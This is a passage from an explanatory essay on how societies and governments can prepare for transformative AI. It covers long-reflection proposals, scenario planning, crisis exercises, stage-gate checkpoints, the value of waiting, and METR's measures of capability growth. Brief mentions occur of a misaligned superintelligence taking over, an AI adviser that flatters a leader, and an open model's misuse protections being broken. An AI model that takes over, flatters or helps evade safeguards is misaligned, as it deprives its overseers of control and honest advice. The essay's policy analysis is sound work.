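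Slowing down also harms people alive now. If a medicine would save 100,000 lives a year, a two-year delay would lead to 200,000 deaths. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes the nineteenth-century Russian radical Alexander Herzen, who asked whether living people should serve as pillars holding up a floor for others to dance on some day. A viatopian can reply that the patients waiting for the medicine would also be among the victims of an engineered pandemic. That seems a good reply when the delay reduces a danger to the people it harms, but it is much weaker when the delay is meant to give a distant civilisation better values.

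### The long reflection

An earlier proposal by MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord would involve a much longer delay. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. People first reach existential security, in which the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. They then spend a long time working out what they want, which Ord calls the *long reflection*, and only afterwards set about achieving humanity's potential. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) reproduces a passage in which researchers at the Global Priorities Institute suggest that the second phase might last tens of thousands of years and come before any attempt to settle other stars. MacAskill once imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, which would be 0.001% of humanity's future if humanity lasts a billion years. He now regards the long reflection as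 one possible form of viatopia.

The first difficulty is reaching the intermediate state. Stocker argues that removing the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or a single dominant power, and that creating either is the sort of irreversible decision that should wait until after the long reflection. The same applies if people have to enhance their own minds to reflect well. The EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Long reflection* concludes that it may therefore make no sense to treat security and reflection as separate stages, because people would be trading one off against the other throughout.

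The second difficulty is ending the reflection. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) points out that small local choices add up within a few decades to changes that are impractical to undo. Preventing this for centuries would take much stronger global control than preventing a nuclear war. People would get used to a static world, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block it, and the intermediate state could become permanent. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* adds that restrictions on physical progress could damage people's reasoning and their capacity for moral progress, which would defeat the purpose of the reflection.

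Ord anticipated part of this. He distinguishes existential security from a single world state and guesses it would need only a bare minimum of binding international rules. He also asks for confidence in the broad direction before each bold and irreversible step, which sounds more like a series of checkpoints than one long pause. MacAskill now says reflection might not take long in calendar time, since superintelligence could do so much of the thinking. Stocker considers an extreme version, in which a planet-sized computer takes about a millionth of a second to repeat all the thinking humans have ever done. But he thinks people could make the fatal mistake earlier, while building the computer.

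Some people would accept a permanent waystation. Another of MacAskill's readers suggested that society should never settle on a final answer and always stay ready to improve. Arel describes a similar idea from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, in which people reflect carefully at every step and never complete one grand inquiry. This removes the worry about when to stop, but only if people can still change course. They could lose that ability if, as Ramsahoye warns, states closed their borders and networks to keep out AI-made propaganda.

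Even Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time to think about especially important decisions. This is a much smaller proposal than the long reflection and avoids most of the objections to it.

### Dividing a much larger gain

Any agreed pause gives someone a reason to break it. Stocker notes that if being first to explore the galaxy is valuable enough, a selfish group will not wait, and other groups will expect it not to. The engineer Eric Drexler explained why rivals might hold back in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), and developed the argument in an essay of the same name for his newsletter, AI Prospects. He uses *Paretotopian* to describe achievable futures in which almost everyone is better off than today and almost nobody is worse off. The term comes from Vilfredo Pareto, the economist after whom changes that help someone and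 harm no one are named.

Suppose two countries have $50 each. If their combined wealth grows by half, to $150, and one takes 90% of it, the other is left with $15, less than it started with. If their combined wealth instead grows a thousandfold, to $100,000, the country with the 10% share still has $10,000. Drexler also assumes, for illustration, that each doubling of a country's wealth adds the same amount of satisfaction. An equal share of the thousandfold gain then adds as much satisfaction as about ten doublings, and taking 90% instead adds less than one more doubling.

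The formula alone does not quite support Drexler's conclusion. Taking 90% instead of half adds 0.85 of a doubling however much the total has grown, so greed adds the same benefit in a rich world as in a poor one. Drexler accepts this and answers that people care far more about doubling what they have now than about doubling a windfall. His point about conflict does not need that assumption. Suppose a country that tries to take 90% and fails is left with its original $50. If total wealth has grown by half, the attempt is worth making unless its chance of failure is above 59%. If wealth has grown a thousandfold, an 8% chance of failure is enough to make the attempt not worthwhile.

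Drexler says this works only if the parties face the whole expansion as a single decision. If they meet it in small steps, each step looks like the first case, and they have reason to fight over it. Splitting a transition into stages could therefore restart the conflict at every stage, unless the parties settle their shares beforehand. In his 2018 talk, Drexler wanted draft agreements that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor could all accept, and he wanted them ready before AI forced governments to rethink their policies. He admits that abundance does less for people who want high rank, and that the wish for power over others remains a problem. Abundance also would not prevent the deep disruption he expects from any great advance in technology.

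### Whether people want the best future at all

Arel argues that most people are "satisficers", who are content once they have met their main needs and desires. They do not try to get the most out of their own lives, let alone the next billion years. Arel treats this as an advantage for viatopia, although it looks like a serious problem for an approach meant to reach a near-best future. A government could offer people health, security and plenty, restrict the most dangerous uses of AI, and win support from many who would never vote for a plan to optimise the universe.

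Arel divides the task of winning support in two. People must first agree to reflect before making large changes that are hard to reverse, and later they must act on its conclusions. A modest goal makes the first part easier but may make the second harder, because contented people have little reason to accept an unfamiliar conclusion that would require sacrifices. Arel hopes that a happier and wiser society would gradually come to endorse such conclusions, but he offers little evidence that it would. A government may also be dishonest if it asks people to support a comfortable life but intends it as a step towards something they have not agreed to. People who want only a good life may reasonably ask to stay in the intermediate state.

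### Turning the list into milestones

MacAskill attaches no measures to his list. To turn an item into a milestone, people would need to choose something observable, set a level and name someone trusted to check it. The examples below illustrate how that might look.

| Item | A milestone someone could check | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Material abundance | In every country, fewer than 1% of people live below a fixed poverty line | Whether poor people have any influence |
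| Technological capability | Laboratories can produce a tested vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new virus | Progress outside medicine |
| Avoiding destructive competition | Every country with a frontier AI developer has admitted foreign inspectors in the past year | Sites that nobody declared |
| Open options | Operators have switched off each critical AI system for a week without losing essential services | People's reluctance to switch it off for good |
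| Stability | Basic rules can change only with large majorities in two successive parliaments | Whether officials obey the rules |

The last two rows show why a checklist would have to specify what should be easy to reverse and what should be hard to reverse, rather than give a single score for reversibility. The same fact would count as a success under one heading and a failure under the other.

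Very low catastrophic risk is hard to confirm because the evidence is mostly an absence of catastrophes. If the risk were 1% a year, which few people would call very low, a society would still have about a 60% chance of going fifty years without a catastrophe. Inspectors could check particular defences, such as stocks of protective equipment, but experts would still have to estimate the overall risk.

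Reflection and fair deliberation are even harder to measure. A survey can record whether people changed their minds after a debate, but not whether their new views are better. To check that better arguments are winning, someone has to know which arguments are better. People can test factual claims by comparing forecasts with what later happened, but to judge moral arguments they would need the answers that the society is supposed to be looking for. A government could report how many citizens' assemblies it had held, but that number wouldn't show whether it had considered their conclusions.

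## Preparing before the details are known

Governments usually have to prepare for a technology before their citizens agree on what they want from it, and often before anyone can describe it. They can commission a study, write scenarios for several possible futures, rehearse a crisis, or bring researchers and the public into the discussion early. They can also pay for things that would be useful whatever happens.

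### Technology assessment

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, after years of voting on matters such as supersonic airliners and missile defence with little expert advice of its own. Committees sent OTA questions, and a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, decided which to accept. For each study, the staff recruited outside experts and people with an interest in the outcome, commissioned papers and wrote a report that compared policy options without recommending one. OTA completed about 750 studies. In a 1983 study, it found little evidence that polygraph tests could screen job applicants, and in 1988 Congress barred most private employers from using them.

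A major study could take two years, by which time Congress might already have voted. OTA also depended on politicians who sometimes disliked its findings. In 1984, just after President Reagan had proposed building a shield against nuclear missiles, it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who thought a near-perfect shield too unlikely to plan around. Some Republicans held the paper against the office. When their party took control of Congress in 1995, it wanted to begin its spending cuts with Congress's own budget. OTA cost about $22 million a year, and its critics said other bodies could do the work. It closed that September. The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), describes neutrality as OTA's strategy for surviving between two parties. Neutrality also seems to have left the office with few committed defenders.

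Assessors need evidence about the technology they are assessing. OTA could review decades of research on polygraphs, but it would have had no comparable research on a machine that nobody had built.

### Scenario planning

Scenario planners describe several futures and ask how a policy would do in each. The oil company Shell made the method famous. In the early 1970s its planners asked managers to imagine oil-exporting countries restricting supply, which happened in 1973. Most accounts of how much this helped Shell come from people who worked there.

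Özcan, Juijn and colleagues applied the method to AI in *Advanced AI* (2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. According to the centre's description of the method, the team listed 25 factors that could change major decisions and kept nine that were fairly independent. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. The nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten types, and eventually published five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Arms Race, Diplomacy and Takeoff.

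In Plateau, progress has slowed by the start of 2027, and an invented company called FrontierAI gambles on a training run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. If the run disappoints, investors lose interest and people have time to get used to AI that is cheap and useful. If it succeeds, other people soon have decisions to make:

- A rival company, OmniAI, matches the breakthrough. It normally publishes its models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can run and alter the model. It decides to publish these too, with protections against misuse.
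- Governments consider restricting such releases and decide against it, partly because public services rely on open models.
- In December 2027 a research collective breaks the protections. OmniAI urges everyone to improve their security, but few people listen.
- After a wave of automated hacking, the United States, the EU and China ban the publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nobody can recall the copies already online.

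The most useful decisions in this story come before there is any proof of harm, as Collingridge would have expected. A government does not decide whether the training run succeeds, so it would need a plan for either result.

A set of scenarios also reflects the judgement of the people who chose them, as the Centre for Future Generations acknowledges. Its team left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they considered these plausible but less relevant to policymakers. Counting the scenarios would therefore be a misleading way to judge how dangerous open models are. Unless there was an international agreement, the team also ruled out any future with both a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China. Taken literally, their definitions would allow the front-runner to be Chinese, so they discarded a future that many Western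 officials would want to consider.

Scenarios about AI go out of date quickly. In 2023, British officials developed a set of scenarios for 2030. They published it in April 2025 and issued a new version in June 2026. The new version, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), has five scenarios, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off".

### Exercises

An exercise makes participants decide what to do about a scenario, a decision that readers can put off. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition but roughly means AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) explains that each exercise presents a national crisis that is also a sign of where AI is heading. A person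 playing the National Security Advisor then leads the participants in working out what the crisis means and what to do.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The participants' recommendations depended on a few judgements, such as whether AI only helps people who could already make such weapons or changes the danger completely. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. Governments benefit from discovering such disagreements before a real pandemic.

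Participants in the exercise about an imaginary virus gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), the priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan. Participants asked for defences against the threat they had just rehearsed, so the choice of scenario partly determines the result. To decide how to divide a budget between the two dangers, an organiser would have to run exercises on both and then find some other way to compare the dangers.

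Governments can also learn the right lesson and fail to act on it. In October 2016, British officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans were inadequate for a severe one. Much of the follow-up was unfinished when COVID-19 arrived. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report (2024) also found that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because it had assumed the next one would be influenza.

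### Anticipatory governance

Assessments, scenarios and exercises mostly involve officials and experts. *Anticipatory governance* is an attempt to involve more people. The American political scientist David Guston uses the term for a society's capacity to manage a new technology while it still can. He divides this capacity into foresight, public engagement and integration. Integration means bringing social questions into the laboratory while researchers are still choosing what to build.

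Guston and his colleagues tried this with nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. They worked at a centre that Arizona State University opened in 2005 with federal money. In 2008 they helped organise discussions at six sites across the United States, where ordinary citizens studied how nanotechnology might be used to enhance human abilities and wrote recommendations. Social scientists also spent months in laboratories, asking researchers why they had chosen one material or method over another. Some researchers changed what they did, which was easy because they had not yet built much.

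Neither the citizens nor the visiting social scientists could stop a project, so the method relied on persuasion. Companies with secrets to protect have less reason than university laboratories to let such visitors in. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected in "If and Then" (2007) that people who discuss a speculative technology tend to start with "if it becomes possible" and soon talk as though it were coming, which takes away attention that existing problems need.

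### Measures that pay off whatever happens

Some preparations do not require guessing which future will arrive. A city that tests its sewage for viruses will learn about ordinary influenza every winter, even if nobody ever releases an engineered virus. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* calls such measures "no regret" investments. The Centre for Future Generations has picked twenty policies for Europe that it expects to work well in all five of its scenarios. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six types of national strategy, then suggest no-regret steps a government could take as a foundation.

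This approach is only as good as the list of futures that people test it against. It also leaves out insurance, which is often worth buying although the buyer will usually have spent the money for nothing. A measure of that kind is worth its cost when

*p × L > c*

where *p* is the chance of the disaster, *L* is the loss the measure would prevent if the disaster happened, and *c* is the cost. If a government can spend $1 billion on protective equipment that would prevent $50 billion of losses in a pandemic, it should buy the equipment as long as the chance of needing it is above 2%. For a new technology, people may disagree about *p* by a factor of a hundred. They can still agree to buy cheap protection, because almost any estimate would justify it, but the expensive measures bring the disagreement back.

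### Which problems can wait for better AI

If AI becomes far more capable than people, it might do much of the preparing for them. One could then argue that alignment is the only problem worth working on now, because a badly misaligned superintelligence would take over and make all other work irrelevant, while an aligned one could solve everything else. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some work should wait. For example, if AI will soon find new drugs much faster than people can, money spent now on searching by hand will achieve little. They would also leave most work on nanotechnology until later, though they want a few people to understand it.

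Other problems could arrive before AI is able to help. Moderately capable AI might let a politician or the head of an AI company seize control of a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because a person who already has money, staff and authority needs less help from AI. A later superintelligence would not restore the balance of power if the new ruler controlled it. People could postpone some problems. For example, countries could agree not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would leave time for AI to help work out who should own what is there.

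A problem may also arrive late although the best chance to deal with it comes early. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons for this:

- **Precedents.** Countries are setting rules for autonomous weapons now, and these may affect how many drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last important one had lasted nearly sixty years almost unchanged.
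- **Long lead times.** Treaties take years to negotiate and people take years to train. Politicians and company heads also tend to stay in their jobs for years, so whoever holds power when superintelligence arrives may have gained it long before.
- **Uncertainty about who will win.** While neither the United States nor China knows which of them will lead, both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future resources to a 20% chance of all of them. Once one of them has won, it has no such reason to share.

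The argument from early arrival is the most convincing, because it requires only a gap of a few months between the danger and the AI that could deal with it. The argument from uncertainty holds only if each country doubts that it will win and trusts the winner to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard. A government that believes it is well ahead also has less reason to sign.

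Capable AI also wouldn't help much if the people in charge couldn't use it. Purchasing and data rules may prevent officials who work on sensitive matters from using the best models. A leader might choose an AI adviser that flatters him, or only a few people might have access to good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore recommend a long list of preparations.

| Aim | What they suggest |
|---|---|
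| Better judgement | Build AI fact-checkers, forecasters and tutors for politicians |
| AI with a sound character | Decide beforehand what a model should do if, say, a president's order may conflict with the constitution |
| Governments that can use AI | Change purchasing rules, secure confidentiality agreements and train staff |
| Awareness | Agree on what would mark the start of rapid change, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers |
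| Responsible leaders | Researchers refuse to work for reckless companies; investors, customers and voters apply pressure too |
| Dispersed power | Spread data centres and chip supplies across democracies, and keep frontier AI available to many parties |
| Slower change at the peak | Require safety tests before release, or have a leading country use its lead to be careful |
| Fair treatment of digital minds | Study what rights they should have; require that sentient ones can refuse tasks for good reasons |
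| Space governance | Restrict claims to resources, and require wide agreement before missions leave the Solar System |
| Expertise | Make sure that at least some people know each problem well |

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the marker of rapid change a "trigger point", but it is only a milestone because they attach no action to it.

They say that much of this preparation costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary, and compare waiting for certainty to buying home insurance when smoke is coming under the door. That is true of training officials, but an unnecessary safety test can harm patients by delaying a useful medicine. They also consider speeding up improvements to AI software now, so that the fastest period of change starts earlier but is slower. There would then be less left to improve once AI could do the research itself, and a shortage of computing power would limit progress sooner.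 But an earlier start would leave less time for treaties, training and the other preparations in the table.

### Riding out the transition

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to prepare for a dangerous transition whose course it can't predict. They worry that a government that expects the first country with AGI to dominate its rivals for good might take great risks to win the race, or to stop someone else from winning. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter rivals' fast-changing AI weapons. They aim to deter conflict and keep options open without trying to win the race or slow it down.

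The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, each superpower feared that a surprise attack would destroy its weapons before it could use them. By the late 1960s, enough weapons would have survived a first strike for leaders to ride out an attack before deciding what to do, and crises became less tense. On a RAND podcast (2026), Mueller compares the AI competition to shooting rapids, where surviving is a large part of the race and governments have little control over the speed of the water, and Frelinger adds that nobody has mapped the river.

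Frelinger and Mueller's concern with expectations exposes a weakness in the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. The Centre discarded futures in which the United States and China escalate their rivalry before AI can automate AI research, because it thought governments would not yet care enough. If Frelinger and Mueller are right, fear of what a rival might soon have could make governments care enough to escalate before then.

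The nuclear comparison is less helpful on defences. Survivable weapons calmed the superpowers partly because neither could protect itself from them, and in 1972 they signed a treaty limiting defences against missiles. If the United States learned to defeat Chinese AI weapons, China might worry less about the United States acting out of panic, or it might fear that it could no longer deter an American attack. The effect would probably depend on whether the new capabilities could also be used to attack, since a backup data centre is less threatening than a weapon that can disable another country's data centre.

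The strategy also assumes that governments have limited influence over the pace of progress. If they could slow it without giving up much, that would be much better than trying to stay stable while it happens. Frelinger and Mueller focus on relations between countries, so dealing with a leader who used AI to seize power at home would require a different plan.

### Can anyone measure preparedness?

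The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security with the Economist Intelligence Unit, scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The scores were based on 140 questions about matters such as laboratories, laws and emergency plans. The average was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9, while New Zealand scored 54.0. COVID-19 appeared about two months later, and both the United States and the United Kingdom lost a far larger share of their people to the disease than New Zealand did.

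Early studies found that the scores were poor predictors. Abbey and colleagues (2020) found that the scores did not predict how well members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, responded. Haider and colleagues (2020) found no correlation between the scores and how fast countries detected the disease or how many people died.

Raw death counts are a poor test, however. Suppose everyone in two countries catches a virus that kills 1% of people over 65 and 0.02% of everyone else. If 25% of people in the first country and 5% in the second are over 65, the first will lose 2,650 people per million and the second 690. The first country has almost four times the death rate, although both were equally unprepared. Rich countries tend to have older populations and to score well on the index. Countries with good laboratories also record more of their deaths, which can make a better-prepared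 country look worse.

Ledesma and colleagues (2023) allowed for both problems by using excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without the pandemic, and adjusting for age. After these adjustments, countries with higher scores tended to have lower mortality. Several members of the team worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps run the index, but the adjustments were reasonable.

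A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either Covid-19 infections or age-adjusted death rates among infected people. Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections. The researchers estimated that, if trust was the cause, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level everywhere might have prevented about 40% of infections, but governments can't buy trust in advance as they can masks.

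The index seems most useful as a list of gaps to fill. The United States had scored very poorly on access to healthcare, for example, but anyone who looked only at the overall ranking would have missed this. A single score for AI readiness would probably be even less reliable, since health officials at least had many past epidemics to learn from.

### The year 2000 problem

COVID-19 showed that countries with good scores could do badly. It is also hard to tell whether preparations worked when nothing goes badly. To save memory, early programmers had stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 a computer might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or shut down a machine. This danger was unusually easy to describe in advance because everyone knew the date and the fault, and engineers could often test a system by setting its clock forward.

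American federal agencies worked through five phases: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. The government set March 1999 as the target for finishing its most important systems, nine months before the real deadline, and agencies reported that 92% of these systems were ready by then. The milestones showed which agencies needed help while there was still time to provide it. The federal government spent about $8.5 billion. The US Department of Commerce put the cost to the country at about $100 billion, and the research company Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 billion to $600 billion.

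Very little went wrong. American intelligence agencies temporarily lost the ability to process some satellite images. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

The economist John Quiggin argued in "The Y2K Scare" (2005) that much of the Y2K spending was unnecessary. Countries such as Italy and South Korea had started late or done much less, yet they also had few problems. He thought that waiting for faults and then fixing them would have been cheaper for most systems. Defenders of the effort, including the US Senate committee that monitored it, pointed to the faults engineers had found and repaired. Countries that started late could also copy other people's methods and install software that manufacturers had already corrected, so they benefited from money spent elsewhere.

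The comparison between countries is good evidence that some of the money was wasted, but weaker evidence that the world could have done without the effort, because no country's experience shows what would have happened if nobody had fixed anything. Waiting for faults to appear would have been fine for an office payroll, which someone could correct before the next payday, but reckless for a power station. In 1997, many owners also did not yet know which of their systems contained the fault.

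## The working parts of a checkpoint

With most new technologies, the people who set a checkpoint have to choose what to look for, when to look and how to respond to what they find. American officials preparing for the year 2000 did not have to make the first two choices, because they knew which fault to look for and when it would appear.

Manufacturers have used checkpoints for decades. In the 1980s Robert Cooper, a Canadian business professor, developed the *stage-gate* method for creating new products, and he presented it in *Stage-gate systems* (1990). A team works in stages, and before each new one senior managers hold a review, called a gate, to decide whether to fund it. As Cooper explains in *The Stage-Gate Model*, the team brings agreed deliverables, such as test results, and the managers judge them against agreed criteria. In an example from KTN's *Stage-Gate*, the deliverable is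 a forecast of market growth and the criterion is growth of at least 6% a year. The managers then choose "go", "kill", "hold" or "recycle", which sends the project back for more work. If they choose "go", they also set the budget, the staff and the date of the next gate.

Managers can enforce a refusal by keeping the money, and their own company bears much of the loss if they choose badly. A government that sets a gate for a private developer often has neither advantage, so it has to spell out more in advance. Suppose a company runs driverless buses in one district and wants to run them across the whole town. The council might set a gate like this:

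| Part | The council's rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | How often a safety driver has to take over |
| Level | Fewer than one takeover per 10,000 km |
| Evidence | Six months of complete logs, checked by an engineer from outside the company |
| Decision-maker | A committee of six councillors |
| Default | The buses stay in their district until a majority agrees |
| Refusal | The company keeps its present routes but may not add any |
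| Resumption | The company may apply again after fixing the fault and logging three more months |

Other kinds of checkpoint need fewer of these parts or different ones. A milestone needs only a measure, a level and evidence. A trigger replaces the committee's vote with an action agreed in advance, and a scheduled review replaces the level with a date.

The first three parts can be hard to settle. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent four researchers to Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, for 11 weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up research there. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports two very different answers. Anthropic's scores on a combined index of AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR attributed most of the acceleration by October 2026 to AI. However,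 employees who used the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average.

Suppose a regulator had agreed to step in once AI doubled the speed of research. Anthropic would have passed that level long ago by its employees' estimates. The central estimate from the test scores was just short of double, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times. The regulator would have needed to say beforehand which measure counted, and whether to act on the central estimate or the top of the range.

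According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, but outsiders could not check its conclusions. Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the material could have helped competitors speed up their own research. That is a fair reason to withhold it from the public, but a weaker reason to withhold it from an inspector bound to secrecy. Companies still decide how much access such evaluators get, so a checkpoint that depends on the evaluators' evidence needs access rights that the company cannot withdraw.

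### If nobody decides

Suppose the bus company hands in its logs and the six councillors split three to three. Under the council's rule, the buses stay where they are. If the rule had instead allowed the company to expand on 1 June unless a majority objected, the same logs and votes would have let the buses run across the whole town from that date. Under this second rule, the buses would also expand if two councillors fell ill and the committee never met.

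American merger law uses the permissive default. Companies planning a large merger notify the government, usually wait 30 days, and may then complete it unless officials have asked for more information or gone to court. This protects businesses from slow officials, and it makes sense because most mergers do little harm.

The default also affects how people behave before the deadline. The bus company has good reason to deliver clear logs early if it can't expand without the committee's approval, but it gains from sending confusing logs in late May if expansion goes ahead unless the committee objects. However, refusing expansion by default lets three councillors who dislike driverless buses keep them out indefinitely without giving a reason, whatever the logs contain. A council could limit both problems by refusing expansion until the committee votes and passing a tied or overdue decision to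 someone else.

Refusals need as much care, because people rarely use a refusal that would hurt them badly. If refusing the expansion also meant withdrawing buses that thousands of people already took to work, the councillors would be tempted to accept poor logs. Cooper's "hold" and "recycle" are useful because they let managers stop a project for a while without ending it. A hold also needs stated conditions for ending it. Without them, the company can't tell which repair would satisfy the council, and the two sides will argue about whether the hold has lasted long enough instead of about the buses.

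### What waiting is worth

A gate delays good projects as well as bad ones, so its benefits have to outweigh the delay. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained how they can in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), which considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. If people may learn more later and cannot undo a project, they should consider both how good it looks on average and what they lose by giving up the chance to decide with better information. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in "Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty".

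Imagine a pesticide that would stay in groundwater for centuries. With probability 0.95 it is safe and gains a country 10 (say, $10 billion), and with probability 0.05 it is poisonous and loses 100. Approving it now is worth

*0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5*

Suppose the government can wait for a perfect test, and the delay reduces the value of any outcome by a tenth. The government then approves the pesticide only if the test shows it is safe, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.95 × 10, or 8.55. This is nearly twice as much, although the chance that the pesticide is safe has not changed.

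Real tests make mistakes. If a test catches 70% of poisonous pesticides and wrongly stops 10% of safe ones, waiting is worth

*0.9 × (0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.3 × 100) ≈ 6.3*

If the test catches only 30% of the poisonous ones, waiting is worth about 4.5, no better than going ahead without it. This calculation treats a delayed poisoning as a tenth less bad than an immediate one. If a poisoning is just as bad later, waiting is worth only 4.2, and the government would do better to skip the test.

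A higher cost of delay reverses the answer for the better tests too:

| Choice | Delay costs 10% | Delay costs 40% | Delay costs 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 8.55 | 5.7 | 3.8 |
| Wait for a test that catches 70% | 6.3 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Wait for a test that catches 30% | 4.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Waiting for the perfect test is worthwhile as long as the delay reduces the value by less than about 53%. For the 70% test, the limit is about 36%. People who disagree about a gate may therefore agree about the danger but differ on how good the test is or how much a year's delay would reduce the value.

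The size of the possible loss also matters. If the country could clean its groundwater, so that a mistake meant a loss of only 10, approving now would be worth 9 and waiting for the perfect test would be worth 8.55. It should approve the pesticide now and monitor the effects, as Collingridge advised for decisions that people can correct easily. If a mistake meant a loss of 1,000, approval after the 70% test would be worth about −5.8. The government should then refuse the pesticide even if it passes, unless somebody finds a better test. People who fear a catastrophe from AI often have a similarly large loss in mind, so a mediocre safety test gives them little reason to change their minds.

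### How much changes during a review

The pesticide does not change while officials test it. An AI model under review doesn't change much either, but its developer goes on building the next one, and so do rivals. If capability doubles every *d* months and a review takes *T* months, then by the end of the review the most capable models are stronger by a factor of

*2^(T/d)*

The usual estimate of *d* is METR's *time horizon*. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. METR pays specialists to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates the times it has not measured. It then gives an AI system six attempts at each task and fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve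 gives the system a 50% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the system can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks and doesn't apply to each one. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

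METR (2026) gives a doubling time of around seven months for the original series, which covered 2019 to 2025. The chart it was using before November 2026 showed a doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR updated the chart that month in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The latest figure is about 3.6 months, as Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), relying on the news site The Information. These are the growth factors for all three:

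| Length of review | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 | 102 |

A small error in *d* hardly matters for a two-month review, but over two years, using 3.6 months instead of 4 raises the result by nearly 60%. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July 2026, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. A reviewer who started on the July model when it was ready and took 11 weeks would probably have finished after the next model was trained.

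The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous contributor to the forum LessWrong, reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in those times as large as the usual variation between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The data are weakest for long tasks. By January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

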